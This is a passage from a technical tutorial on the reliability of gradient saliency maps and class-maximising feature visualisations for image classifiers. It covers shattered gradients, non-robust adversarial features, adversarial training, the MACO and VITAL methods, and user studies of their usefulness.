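Muzellec and colleagues chose the cut-off to maximise this score, though on separate images. The bigger problem is that unfiltered guided backpropagation scores much better than the plain gradient, although its maps hardly depend on the class. Filtering also turns scattered bright pixels into patches, and deleting a patch hides more of an object than deleting the same number of scattered pixels. Filtering barely changed a second score, which tests random sets of pixels. For the plain gradient, it went from 0.40 to 0.39. Muzellec and colleagues found that grainy maps, even random ones, tend to do better on this second score.

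Their other evidence is that the filtered gradient predicted nearby changes in the output almost as well as the full gradient. This cannot hold for every change, because a small step along the full gradient changes the output in proportion to the sum of the squared derivatives, and the fine grain contributes to that sum. So although filtering makes maps easier to read, it may also remove something the network responds to. Filtering helped less on a vision transformer, where Muzellec and colleagues suspect the grain has a different cause.

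### How depth scrambles the gradient

Depth may add to the noise. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) studied untrained ReLU networks that take a single number as input, and plotted the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer the derivative changed gradually, like a random walk, but with 24 layers it looked like white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated.

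Their explanation comes from counting active units. Suppose each layer has $N$ units and random weights with variance $2/N$. Each input activates half the units in a layer, and two different inputs have a quarter of the units active in common. Going back one layer multiplies the variance of the gradient, and the covariance between the gradients at the two inputs, by

$$N \cdot \frac{2}{N} \cdot \frac{1}{2} = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad N \cdot \frac{2}{N} \cdot \frac{1}{4} = \frac{1}{2}$$

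The correlation between the two gradients is therefore $1/2^L$ after $L$ layers, or about one 17-millionth after 24. Skip connections slow this decay a great deal. In networks that combine them with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, the correlation falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$, and Balduzzi and colleagues predict a typical value of 0.1 for 100 layers.

The result applies to untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect. It also compares gradients at different inputs, whereas speckle is a difference between neighbouring pixels in one map. Two nearly identical photographs would share far more than a quarter of their active units. The theory fits the swings Smilkov and colleagues saw when they changed a photograph imperceptibly, but it doesn't establish that depth caused them.

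### Perturbations that teach a network

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed from the gradient, that makes a network misclassify it but is invisible to people. On standard networks, these perturbations also look like speckle. If the speckle were only an artefact, a new network should learn nothing useful about the classes from it.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested this. They define a feature as a function $f$ of the image, scaled to average zero. With labels $y$ of 1 and −1, the feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed alteration $\delta$:

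$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] \geq \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\, y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary images, but a small alteration to the image can make it indicate a wrong label.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each training image, the researchers picked a target class, perturbed the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. A photograph that still looked like a cat might now be labelled "deer". They then trained a new network on the relabelled images and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

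With random targets, the new network scored 63.3%, against 10% for guessing and 95.3% for ordinary training. In a second version, every class had a fixed target, so all the cats, for example, were labelled "deer". This is a harder test, because a network that learned what cats look like to people would call every test cat a deer and be wrong. The new network still scored 43.7%. On a restricted version of ImageNet, the two scores were 87.9% and 64.4%.

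Ilyas and colleagues also trained five architectures on the images with fixed targets. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the original perturbations. One would expect this if different networks pick up the same non-robust features.

Two published replies narrowed the conclusion. Gabriel Goh found that some visible class information leaks into the version with random targets, enough to explain a small part of its accuracy. The version with fixed targets avoids this problem because visible information there points to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran built perturbations that fooled one network but not others trained the same way, and a new network could not learn the classes from them. Ilyas and colleagues accept that some perturbations do not use features of the data.

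Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10. To make perturbations that do not transfer, they pushed one network's prediction towards the target class while keeping the predictions of an ensemble of other networks on the original class.

| Test accuracy on clean images | Random targets | Fixed targets |
|---|---|---|
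| Ordinary perturbations, Ilyas and colleagues | 63.3% | 43.7% |
| Ordinary perturbations, Crawford and colleagues | 62.0% | 33.4% |
| Non-transferring perturbations, Crawford and colleagues | 11.3% | 7.8% |

The balance between the two kinds depended on the size of the perturbation. Crawford and colleagues measured the share of successful perturbations that hardly affected the output of four other networks with different random starting weights. For a standard ResNet-50, this share was 39.6% when each pixel value could change by up to 3 out of 255, and 0.2% when it could change by up to 8. A gradient map describes even smaller changes, so it may contain more patterns specific to one network than the headline accuracies suggest. The comparison is loose because their perturbations came from 100 successive gradient steps, while a map uses a single gradient.

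Whether non-robust features count as features depends partly on the definition. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that perturbations made on ordinary classifiers were largely useless to networks that learn without labels, while robust features remained useful. It calls non-robust features shortcuts specific to a particular way of training. This changes little for someone debugging an ordinary classifier, because the patterns still carry information about the class and the classifier depends on them.

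In a newer explanation, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Gorton and Lewis attribute adversarial examples to superposition, where a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. The directions for different features then cannot all be at right angles. If one feature lies along (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8), adding 1 unit of the first also raises the reading for the second by 0.6. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that perturbations exploit such overlaps by activating features in combinations that natural images do not produce. If so, a gradient could highlight a pixel pattern because two real features interfere, even if that pattern never helped the network classify a real photograph. Interference alone would not easily explain the relabelling experiment, though,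 unless features overlap in similar ways in different networks.

### Gradients as a picture of the data

Srinivas and Fleuret's suggestion that logits also act as a rough model of each class's images can be written as follows:

$$p(x, c) = \frac{\exp(z_c(x))}{Z} \qquad \Rightarrow \qquad \nabla_x \log p(x \mid c) = \nabla_x z_c(x)$$

Here $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, so it disappears from the gradient. Dividing by the total over all classes gives back the usual softmax probabilities. The classifier therefore contains an implicit density model, which assigns higher density to images it treats as typical of a class. The logit gradient shows how to change the image to make it more typical of that class.

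The pixels that would make an image more typical of a class can differ from those that separate the classes. Suppose two-pixel images of class 1 cluster around (2, 3) and those of class 2 around (0, 3), with the same normal spread of standard deviation 1. At the image (1, 1), the gradient of the log-density is (1, 2) for class 1 and (−1, 2) for class 2. Both gradients give pixel 2 the larger value, because it is much darker in this image than in a typical image of either class. Their difference is (2, 0), so pixel 2 does not help distinguish the classes.

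Srinivas and Fleuret suspected that gradients look structured when the implicit density resembles the real distribution of images. To test this, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, small photographs in 100 classes, and changed the quality of the density model with score matching. This method adds the following quantity to the training loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\operatorname{tr}\big(\nabla_x^2 \log p(x)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \nabla_x \log p(x) \rVert^2\Big]$$

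Lowering the first term makes the log-density bend downwards around real images, and lowering the second makes it level there, so together they place real images near peaks. Srinivas and Fleuret trained another network to raise the first term instead, and for a third they penalised only the size of the gradient. To see what each density model contained, they produced images by following the gradient that raises a class's score, then used a separately trained network to classify them.

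| Training | Accuracy on test photographs | Generated images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Opposite of score matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Gradient penalty only | 76.6% | 80.1% |

The gradient maps followed the same broad pattern. They were clearest with score matching or the gradient penalty, and noisiest with the opposite of score matching. This supports a link between the density model and the appearance of the map, but the gradient penalty did better than score matching even though it has no term for modelling density, so smoothness might be the real cause. The standard network's density model also gave noisy images a higher density than real ones, which makes it a weak explanation for any structure in ordinary maps.

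Srinivas and Fleuret also deleted the pixels that each map ranked as least important and measured the standard network's accuracy on what remained. The network stayed more accurate when the maps came from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks than when they came from its own gradient. They take this as evidence that those maps explain more, which is odd because the maps came from different networks than the one being explained. As with Binder and colleagues' blurring test, a map that only locates the object could do well.

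They advise avoiding logit gradients for interpretation or using them only with networks trained in one of these two ways. For a network already in use, the logit difference recommended earlier at least removes what the two classes have in common.

### Why adversarially trained networks have cleaner gradients

Ilyas and colleagues derived one reason from a simple model. Images of the two classes follow normal distributions with averages $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$. The best ordinary classifier has a gradient proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Adversarial training replaces $\Sigma$ with

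$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

where a smaller $\lambda$ corresponds to larger allowed perturbations. The table applies this formula to two independent pixels with $\lambda = 10$.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average in the first class | 1 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 0.1 |
| Accuracy using this pixel alone | 84% | 84% |
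| Gradient after standard training | 1 | 10 |
| Gradient after adversarial training | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Both pixels are equally informative, but changing pixel 2 by 0.1 erases its signal. Standard training gives pixel 2 a gradient ten times as large as pixel 1's to make up for its narrow range. Adversarial training reduces pixel 2's gradient, so the overall gradient is much closer to the visible difference between the class averages, which is mostly in pixel 1. This reduction also lowers the classifier's accuracy from 92% to 86%.

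The cleaner gradient thus correctly describes a different classifier, one that relies much less on a useful pixel. It does not describe the original any better. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, reports the same kind of loss on artificial data with known features, where adversarial training dropped exactly the non-robust ones. Crawford and colleagues found that adversarial training roughly quadrupled the smallest perturbation able to alter the features used by a network on CIFAR-10, from 0.013 to 0.051 of the brightness range. The sparsity penalty implicit in adversarial training can thin out the map further.

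Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measured what this does to the maps of real networks. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the Gini index of the plain gradient from 0.49 to 0.68. The index is higher when a few pixels hold most of the total. Accuracy on ordinary images dropped from 90.9% to 80.5%. The maps changed less when the team added noise to the image, but they changed more relative to the change in the logits. On Fashion MNIST, the measure of this relative instability rose from 11.0 to 13.1.

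Blurring the activations inside the network during adversarial training reduced that figure to 11.8 and kept most of the sparsity. In a 65-person study, participants found the resulting maps more sufficient and trustworthy. Neither the sparsity nor the participants' trust shows that a map reflects the network's behaviour more accurately.

There is better evidence that the gradients of robust networks point to things people can see. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a forum essay, describes an experiment in which Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo used adversarially trained networks to compute changes to photographs. The changes were no larger than 30, while two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. They altered what people reported seeing in images shown for up to 0.8 seconds, but random changes of the same size had no effect. Robust networks still don't necessarily categorise images as people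 do, so a clean map doesn't show that a network classifies an image for the reasons a person would.

Adversarial training may also be unnecessary for clear patterns. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) changed only the backward pass of standard networks, replacing ReLU's all-or-nothing rule with a multiplier that rises smoothly with the unit's input. If the multiplier follows a cumulative normal curve with standard deviation 1, for example, a unit with input −0.1 passes 46% of the signal and one with input 0.1 passes 54%, where the hard rule gives 0% and 100%. They softened max pooling similarly.

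Ten steps along the softened signal for "ostrich" added recognisable necks, eyes and beaks to photographs without ostriches. Steps along the ordinary gradient with the same settings mostly gave noise. Across ResNet-50, VGG and a vision transformer, the softened signal did better than the ordinary gradient in 46 of 60 comparisons.

This suggests that standard networks contain visible class patterns, and that abrupt switching in the backward pass hides them. The speckle may still be meaningful, because the softened signal is no longer the derivative for networks with ReLU or max pooling. Guided backpropagation also changes the backward rules, and it failed the randomisation check, so there is good reason to repeat that check with the softened signal.

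If the network in use was trained in the standard way, inspecting an adversarially trained copy is a poor substitute for inspecting the network itself. Inspecting the copy might reveal a suspicious pattern in the training data, but the practitioner would then have to look for that pattern in the original network.

### Checks to run on a speckled map

Shifting the image tests for grid patterns. The practitioner cuts two crops from a larger photograph, one a single pixel to the right of the other, computes a map for each and aligns the maps by the photograph's content. In the stride example, a spot with a gradient of 2 in the first crop would have a gradient of 1 in the second. The practitioner then repeats this with a shift equal to the network's total stride, so that the grid falls on the same content in both crops. The total stride is 32 pixels if the network reduces a width of 224 to 7.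 If the maps disagree after a shift of 1 but agree, away from the borders, after a shift of 32, that suggests the grid is the cause. If they disagree after both, the derivative is probably fluctuating for some other reason.

A related test reapplies the image augmentations used in training. Crawford and colleagues trained their networks with random crops, flips, small rotations and colour changes, then applied the same augmentations to perturbed images. Ordinary perturbations still produced the target class 95.1% of the time. Non-transferring ones did so 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of those images returned to their original class. To try this on a gradient map, one can step along the gradient until the prediction changes, apply the training augmentations to the image, and check whether the new prediction remains.

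Training the network again with another random seed helps separate a quirk of one set of weights from something in the data. One test is to take a small step along the first network's gradient and see whether the second network's output moves in the same direction. This is more informative than comparing the two maps pixel by pixel, because two networks can use the same fine texture and still have different speckle. Networks with the same architecture also share strides, so at least one comparison should use an architecture that shrinks the image differently. If the effect doesn't transfer, the first network may still depend on the pattern, but the dependence is probably specific to that training run.

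The most direct test of whether the pattern carries class information is a small version of the relabelling experiment. The practitioner perturbs each training image towards a fixed wrong class, relabels it as that class, trains a fresh network on the results and tests it on clean images with their true labels. Accuracy well above chance means that the perturbations contain information that predicts the class on new data. Random noise of the same size is a useful control because a network trained on noisy images with the same wrong labels should learn to match the visible objects to those labels and score near zero. Removing the low frequencies from each perturbation before adding it tests the fine grain separately.

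This test describes perturbations over a whole dataset, so it cannot confirm that one bright pixel in one map reflects a real feature. A negative result also does not rule out suppressors, which have no predictive value on their own.

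## Making an image that maximises a class score, and checking it

Because input optimisation starts from noise, it can in principle reveal a pattern that no test image contains. But it can also produce images very unlike the training data, and the practitioner then has to work out whether they are relevant to ordinary images.

### The procedure

Let $f(x)$ be the output to maximise. The basic algorithm has four steps:

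1. Choose $f$, such as a class logit, or the average activation of one filter over its whole grid.
2. Start from an image $x$ of faint random noise.
3. Compute the gradient of $f$ with respect to the pixels and move the image a little way along it:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$$

4. Repeat step 3 a fixed number of times, or until the score stops rising.

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still uses this update, and leaves the step size $\eta$ and the number of steps to the user. *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 steps at a learning rate of 0.05 with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues remark that nobody has a principled way to choose when to stop. The score usually has many local peaks, so a different starting image can produce a different picture.

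An image can be optimised to maximise either the logit or the probability of a class. *Feature Visualization* reports better-looking images from logits, perhaps because a probability can also rise when rival logits fall, and perhaps also because softmax makes optimisation harder. However, logits include the shared term, which does not affect the probabilities. For the two earlier networks with identical probabilities, an image optimised for the first logit would lie along (2, 1) for one and (2, 6) for the other. Optimising the difference between the two logits gives an image along (1, 1) for both.

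### The extreme is not the typical

The classifier with weights (1, −1), which subtracts a suppressor from an informative pixel, is simple enough to optimise by hand. Its inputs are $x_1 = z + n$ and $x_2 = n$, where $z$ is the label and $n$ is noise. Inputs in the class $z = 1$ therefore have the form $(1 + n,\ n)$. They centre on (1, 0), and all of them score exactly 1.

The gradient is (1, −1) everywhere. Starting from (0.2, 0.1) with $\eta = 0.5$, the image moves to (0.7, −0.4), then to (1.2, −0.9), and it never stops. Something has to limit its size. Among all images of length $r$, the highest score belongs to the one that points along the weights:

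$$x^* = \frac{r}{\sqrt{2}}\,(1,\,-1), \qquad f(x^*) = r\sqrt{2}$$

With the norm limited to $r = 5$, the input that maximises the score $x_1 - x_2$ is (3.54, −3.54). Its score is 7.07, about seven times that of any real member of the class. The penalty $\lambda \lVert x \rVert^2$ that Simonyan and colleagues used gives the same direction, because $x_1 - x_2 - \lambda \lVert x \rVert^2$ is largest at $\frac{1}{2\lambda}(1, -1)$.

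The image recovers the network's weights exactly, up to scale, but it misrepresents the class. A viewer would conclude that the class has a bright first pixel and a dark second one, when the second pixel averages 0 in both classes.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose asking a different question. Instead of looking for the single highest-scoring image, they take the distribution of natural images $p(x)$ and give more weight to images with a high score:

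$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,\exp\big(\beta f(x)\big)$$

They prove that, of all distributions that reach a given average score, this one stays closest to $p$ in Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the two-pixel example $f(x)$ equals $z$, so the reweighting makes the label 1 more common and leaves the noise alone. The average image becomes $(\tanh\beta,\ 0)$, which is (0.96, 0) for $\beta = 2$, so it moves towards the class average but never past it.

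Even under a perfect model of natural images, the most probable image would not be typical. Suppose an image had 150,528 independent values, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The most probable image would be uniform grey, but nearly every image drawn from the distribution would be about 388 units away from it and look like static.

### What each constraint adds

Without constraints, input optimisation on a standard network mostly produces fine-grained noise. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compares the resulting patterns to adversarial examples. Practitioners therefore constrain the optimisation, and every constraint adds something to the image that did not come from the network.

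**Frequency penalties** discourage rapid changes between neighbouring pixels. Total variation, for instance, adds up the absolute differences between neighbours. The pixel row 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, and the row 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1, although both contain the same amount of white. Blurring the image after each step has a similar effect. Both methods suppress real edges and fine textures as well as noise, so a smooth result is not evidence that the network gives smooth images higher class scores.

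**Random transformations** shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each gradient step, so that only patterns that survive such changes can build up. *Feature Visualization* shifts by up to 16 pixels, scales by up to 5%, rotates by up to 5 degrees, then shifts again by up to 8 pixels. This works well against grid patterns. In the earlier stride example, the gradient alternated between 2 and 1 along a row. A shift of one pixel swaps the two values, so over many random shifts they average to 1.5 everywhere. The transformations also remove any pattern the network recognises only at an exact position or angle, such as a faint texture tied to exact pixel positions. A white square that matters only in the top-left corner might survive a shift of a few pixels.

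**Fourier parametrisation** describes the image as a sum of waves and adjusts the waves instead of the pixels:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot u)$$

Here $u$ holds the adjustable wave coefficients, $w$ holds a fixed scale for each frequency, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns waves back into pixels. With plain gradient steps, each frequency in the image changes at a rate proportional to $w^2$. If $w$ is 1 for a coarse wave and 0.1 for a fine one, the fine wave grows a hundred times more slowly for the same gradient. The change of coordinates does not move the peaks of $f$, so in theory it only affects which peak the search reaches and how fast. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the change also acts as a constraint, since it reduced fine patterns when every other constraint was off. The search was still making slow progress after thousands of steps, so the stopping point also affects how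 much fine detail appears.

**Learned priors** use a second network, trained to generate realistic images, and search only among images that it can produce or to which it assigns high probability. The results look the most like photographs, but they are the most doubtful evidence about the classifier. If an image optimised for "dumbbell" includes an arm, the arm may come from the classifier or from a generator trained on many gym photographs.

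Most practical recipes combine several constraints. *SALVE* (2025), for example, uses total variation, a penalty on large pixel values and random transformations together.

### Magnitude-constrained optimisation

Recipes that worked on VGG gave poor pictures on later architectures. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, optimised an image for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes on a vision transformer and found far more energy in the high frequencies than photographs have. Their remedy, MACO, separates each wave into a magnitude, meaning how strong it is, and a phase, meaning where its peaks fall. It fixes all the magnitudes $r$ at their average over natural photographs and optimises only the phases $\varphi$:

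$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_\varphi\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[f\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\big|\mathcal{F}(x)\big|$$

The random transformation $\tau$ adds noise and crops the image. The motivation is that people recognise objects mainly from phase.

The two-pixel classifier shows the effect. A two-pixel image has only two waves, the sum $x_1 + x_2$ and the difference $x_1 - x_2$, and their phases are plus or minus signs. In the training data, the difference always has magnitude 1, and the sum has an average magnitude of 4.85 if the noise has a standard deviation of 3. MACO must make the difference +1 to raise the score, but the sign of the sum does not matter, so it ends at (2.93, 1.93) or (−1.93, −2.93). Both are ordinary members of the class with a score of 1, a large improvement on (3.54, −3.54). But the classifier ignores the sum, so the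 overall brightness of both images comes entirely from the training data.

Similarly, fixing the magnitudes of a full-sized image fixes its total contrast, so the image must contain that much contrast even if a small patch would be enough for the network. Fel and colleagues add a transparency mask that fades out regions where the gradients stayed small during the optimisation.

Six other classifiers recognised the intended class in 48 to 97% of the images optimised with MACO on three networks, compared with 20 to 64% of those optimised with the Fourier method. Removing the crops and the noise from MACO raised the logit from about 5 to 11.7 but made the images look less like photographs, which is the same trade-off between a high score and a natural appearance as in the two-pixel case.

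Fel and colleagues also point out that an image may have to depart from natural statistics to reveal a spurious feature. This seriously limits MACO for debugging, because a shortcut such as a stamped-on trigger pattern may look nothing like a natural photograph. MACO is still used, for instance in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025).

### VITAL

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces maximisation with distribution matching. It takes about 50 real reference images, usually photographs of the class, and records how strongly each filter in several layers responds to them. It then adjusts a noise image until the activations it produces have a similar distribution.

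The comparison sorts both sets of activations and matches them by rank. Suppose a filter's activations at three positions are (3, 1, 2) for the current image and, in sorted order, (0, 0, 4) for the reference images. The largest current value gets the largest reference value as its target, so the full target is (4, 0, 0). The reference images determine how often and how strongly the filter should respond, while the current image determines where. This discourages the repeated eyes and beaks that fill many optimised images, because a real photograph rarely activates an "eye" filter everywhere.

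The table gives results for ResNet-50. Görgün and colleagues used both the network itself and CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. DeepInversion is an older method that also uses feature statistics.

| Images | Classified correctly by the ResNet-50 | Classified correctly by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
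| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% |

The low figure for MACO is hard to reconcile with the success Fel and colleagues reported on other classifiers, though the networks and settings differed. Görgün and colleagues also found that MACO's score dropped to 2.1% when they raised the image size from 224 to 1,024 pixels. These methods' scores evidently depend a good deal on who chose the settings.

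VITAL's images are much easier to recognise, partly because of the reference photographs it uses. When Görgün and colleagues added 5, 10 and 20 images from outside the class to the reference set, CLIP's accuracy on the generated images fell from 66.6% to 61.0%, 56.2% and 47.3%, while the ResNet-50 still classified at least 99.8% of them correctly. The references therefore changed the images with little effect on the classifications of the network under study. If every reference photograph of a dumbbell includes an arm, VITAL's images will tend to include one whether or not the class score depends on it.

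For units inside the network, VITAL reduces this problem by weighting each activation by its relevance to the chosen unit. When Görgün and colleagues tried the same weighting on the class "agaric", a mushroom, the background and the stem faded, leaving mainly the cap. They describe a trade-off between making pictures people understand and keeping them faithful to the network. However, the relevance scores come from LRP, and common versions of LRP barely depend on a network's upper layers, so it would be sensible to run the randomisation check on the scores before trusting them to remove the background.

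Zhou and colleagues instead use a learned prior, sampling from $q$ with a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. They acknowledge that this prior may favour natural-looking explanations and miss unnatural evidence that the network uses.

### Do optimised images activate the same units as photographs?

An optimised image for "cat" gives the cat logit a high value by construction. That leaves open whether it does so in the way a photograph of a cat does. Geirhos and colleagues devised a check for this. They recorded the activations of every layer of Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier, for photographs and for images optimised with the *Feature Visualization* method. For each layer they computed Spearman's rank correlation between the activations of pairs of images, and put the result on a common scale:

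$$\text{similarity} = \frac{s_{\text{opt}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{opt}}$ is the average correlation between optimised images and photographs of the same class, $s_{\text{same}}$ is the average between two photographs of the same class, and $s_{\text{diff}}$ is the average between photographs of different classes. A similarity of 1 means that the optimised image resembles a photograph of its class as much as another photograph of that class does, and 0 means that it resembles one only as much as a photograph of a different class does. For example, if a layer had $s_{\text{opt}} = 0.21$, $s_{\text{same}} = 0.30$ and $s_{\text{diff}} = 0.20$, the similarity would be 0.1.

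The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In the first two thirds, an optimised image of a cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza is. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation showed the same pattern. A full comparison across the network's 138 layers and sub-layers would have taken about 1,800 years, so Geirhos and colleagues used ten random classes, ten optimised images for each, and a sample of the possible pairs.

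To check whether any unusual image would fail this test, Geirhos and colleagues replaced the photographs behind the two baselines with photographs from ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set, and from NINCO, whose objects belong to none of the ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, two photographs of the same NINCO class still had much more similar activations than an optimised image and an ImageNet photograph of its target class. An ordinary change of dataset is therefore not enough to explain the result.

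Low similarity in the earliest layers is only weak evidence against the optimised images, since a drawing of a cat also differs from a photograph in colour and texture. The middle layers matter more, because units there respond to parts of objects. The rise in similarity near the end is weak support for the images, because the optimisation directly targets the last layer. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that optimised images do not explain how networks process natural ones, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one network and one method from 2017. MACO and VITAL could do better, but a good result from VITAL would prove less because it optimises for realistic activations.

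A supplier can also modify a model to change how its optimised images look without materially changing its behaviour on ordinary photographs, so these images are poor evidence when the model comes from someone else.

### When an optimised image is guaranteed to be informative

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what a viewer could learn if the optimisation worked perfectly. Let $f$ map images with pixel values between 0 and 1 to scores between 0 and 1. Suppose the viewer receives the exact images that minimise and maximise $f$, along with their scores $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$, and has to predict $f$ for other images. Always guessing the midpoint of the two scores gives an error of at most $(f_{\max} - f_{\min})/2$.

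Their theorem is that no method of interpreting the two images can guarantee anything better. For any prediction rule $D$ and any neural network $f$, there is another neural network $f'$ with the same two extreme images and the same extreme scores for which

$$\max_x \big| f'(x) - D(x) \big| \;\geq\; \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

Two functions of a single pixel illustrate the construction. The first stays at 0 until the pixel reaches 0.5, then climbs to 1. The second climbs from 0 to 1 by the time the pixel reaches 0.5, then stays there. Both have a minimum at pixel value 0 and a maximum at 1, so the viewer receives the same pair of images for both. When the pixel is 0.5, the first function equals 0 and the second equals 1, so any prediction based on the images is off by at least 0.5 for one of them.

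The result also holds for functions that only increase or only decrease, and functions made of flat pieces like these. In general, the viewer cannot even tell whether a new image will score closer to the maximum or to the minimum. A small enough known limit on how steeply $f$ can change helps the viewer tell which. Full prediction is guaranteed only for constant functions and straight-line functions of a single input.

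The guarantee does not cover even a weighted sum of two pixels. The functions $x_1$, $1 - x_2$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + x_1 - x_2)$ all equal 1 at the image (1, 0) and 0 at (0, 1), but at (1, 1) they equal 1, 0 and 0.5. From the two extreme images alone, we cannot tell whether the classifier uses the first pixel, the second or both. Penalising the size of the image fixes this case, because the optimised image is then proportional to the weights, but this works only if the practitioner already knows that the function is linear.

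The theorem describes the worst case. It does not show how often training produces pairs of networks that differ this much, which Geirhos and colleagues leave open. People can still do well with optimised images of particular networks, but they have no guarantee beforehand that a given network is one of those.

### How much the pictures help people

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well images help people predict what activates a filter in Inception-V1. Participants saw reference images that strongly or weakly activate one filter, then predicted which of two new photographs would activate it more. The reference images were either optimised images or real photographs from the ImageNet validation set.

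| Reference images | Correct with optimised images | Correct with real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, 10 participants | 82% | 92% |
| One strongly activating image only, second experiment | 65% | 73% |

Participants who saw no reference images scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, so optimised images carry some information about the network. Real photographs carried more, and people gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with them. Experts did no better than lay people. Filters that looked especially easy to interpret gave only slightly better results than randomly chosen ones, and the difference was not significant.

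Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as they could by choosing new photographs with very high and very low activations, so 82% is closer to an upper limit than to everyday performance. The real reference images may have had some advantage because they came from the same collection as the photographs to be judged. But practitioners usually want to predict how a network treats photographs, so that advantage would carry over to practice.

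In 2021 Zimmermann and colleagues made the task more causal. The two new images were copies of the same photograph with different parts covered, and participants had to predict which one activated the unit more. According to Geirhos and colleagues, this experiment found no evidence that optimised images gave a better causal understanding than simple alternatives, and real photographs again did better. Geirhos and colleagues also analysed 84 units from the data of a later paper, *Scale alone does not improve mechanistic interpretability in vision models*, by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel. They found that people understood a unit somewhat better when the gradient's direction changed less over the first steps of the optimisation. The correlation was −0.36, and it weakened when they averaged over the whole path.

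Fel and colleagues ran a version of the covered-photograph task with 174 participants, using class logits instead of internal units. MACO images made the odds of a correct answer 2 to 2.5 times as high as with no images, while Fourier images gave no significant improvement. In a pilot study with the original cover placement, people without any images scored 83%, often because one cover hid only background, so Fel and colleagues changed the placement. They did not include real photographs as a comparison.

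The study of VITAL on this type of task has the same gap. Its 42 participants answered correctly 95% of the time with VITAL's images for internal units, against 89% with MACO's, but the test covered only nine units. In a separate study with 58 participants, people's own descriptions of VITAL images were closer to the true class name than their descriptions of MACO or DeepInversion images.

Ratings of clarity are weaker evidence still. Zhou and colleagues asked four people and two AI models to rate, from 1 to 4, how clearly sets of images conveyed a shared idea. The sets represented 100 learned combinations of units in DINOv3, a recent vision network. The people gave Zhou and colleagues' diffusion-based images 2.92 and MACO images 1.92. However, a good image generator can produce sets that convey a clear shared idea without accurately representing the network.

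### A routine for optimised images

Several random starts for each class are a sensible first step, because a pattern that appears from only one start may be an accident of the search. Agreement between starts is reassuring but limited, since they share the same constraints. Adding a term to the objective that rewards differences between the images can also help. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit that seemed to detect the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. The more varied images showed fur without eyes, and the real photographs that activated the unit included one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture. The extra term can also introduce irrelevant details, so the images it produces suggest ideas that still need checking.

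The next step is to change the constraints. Total variation with random shifts, the Fourier method and MACO each favour different patterns, so a feature that appears with all three is less likely to come from any one of them. At least one run should use weak constraints, in case the fault is a small or unnatural mark that stronger ones would remove. With VITAL, the practitioner can change the reference photographs instead. If an arm disappears from the dumbbell image when the new references show only dumbbells without arms, it probably came from the earlier references.

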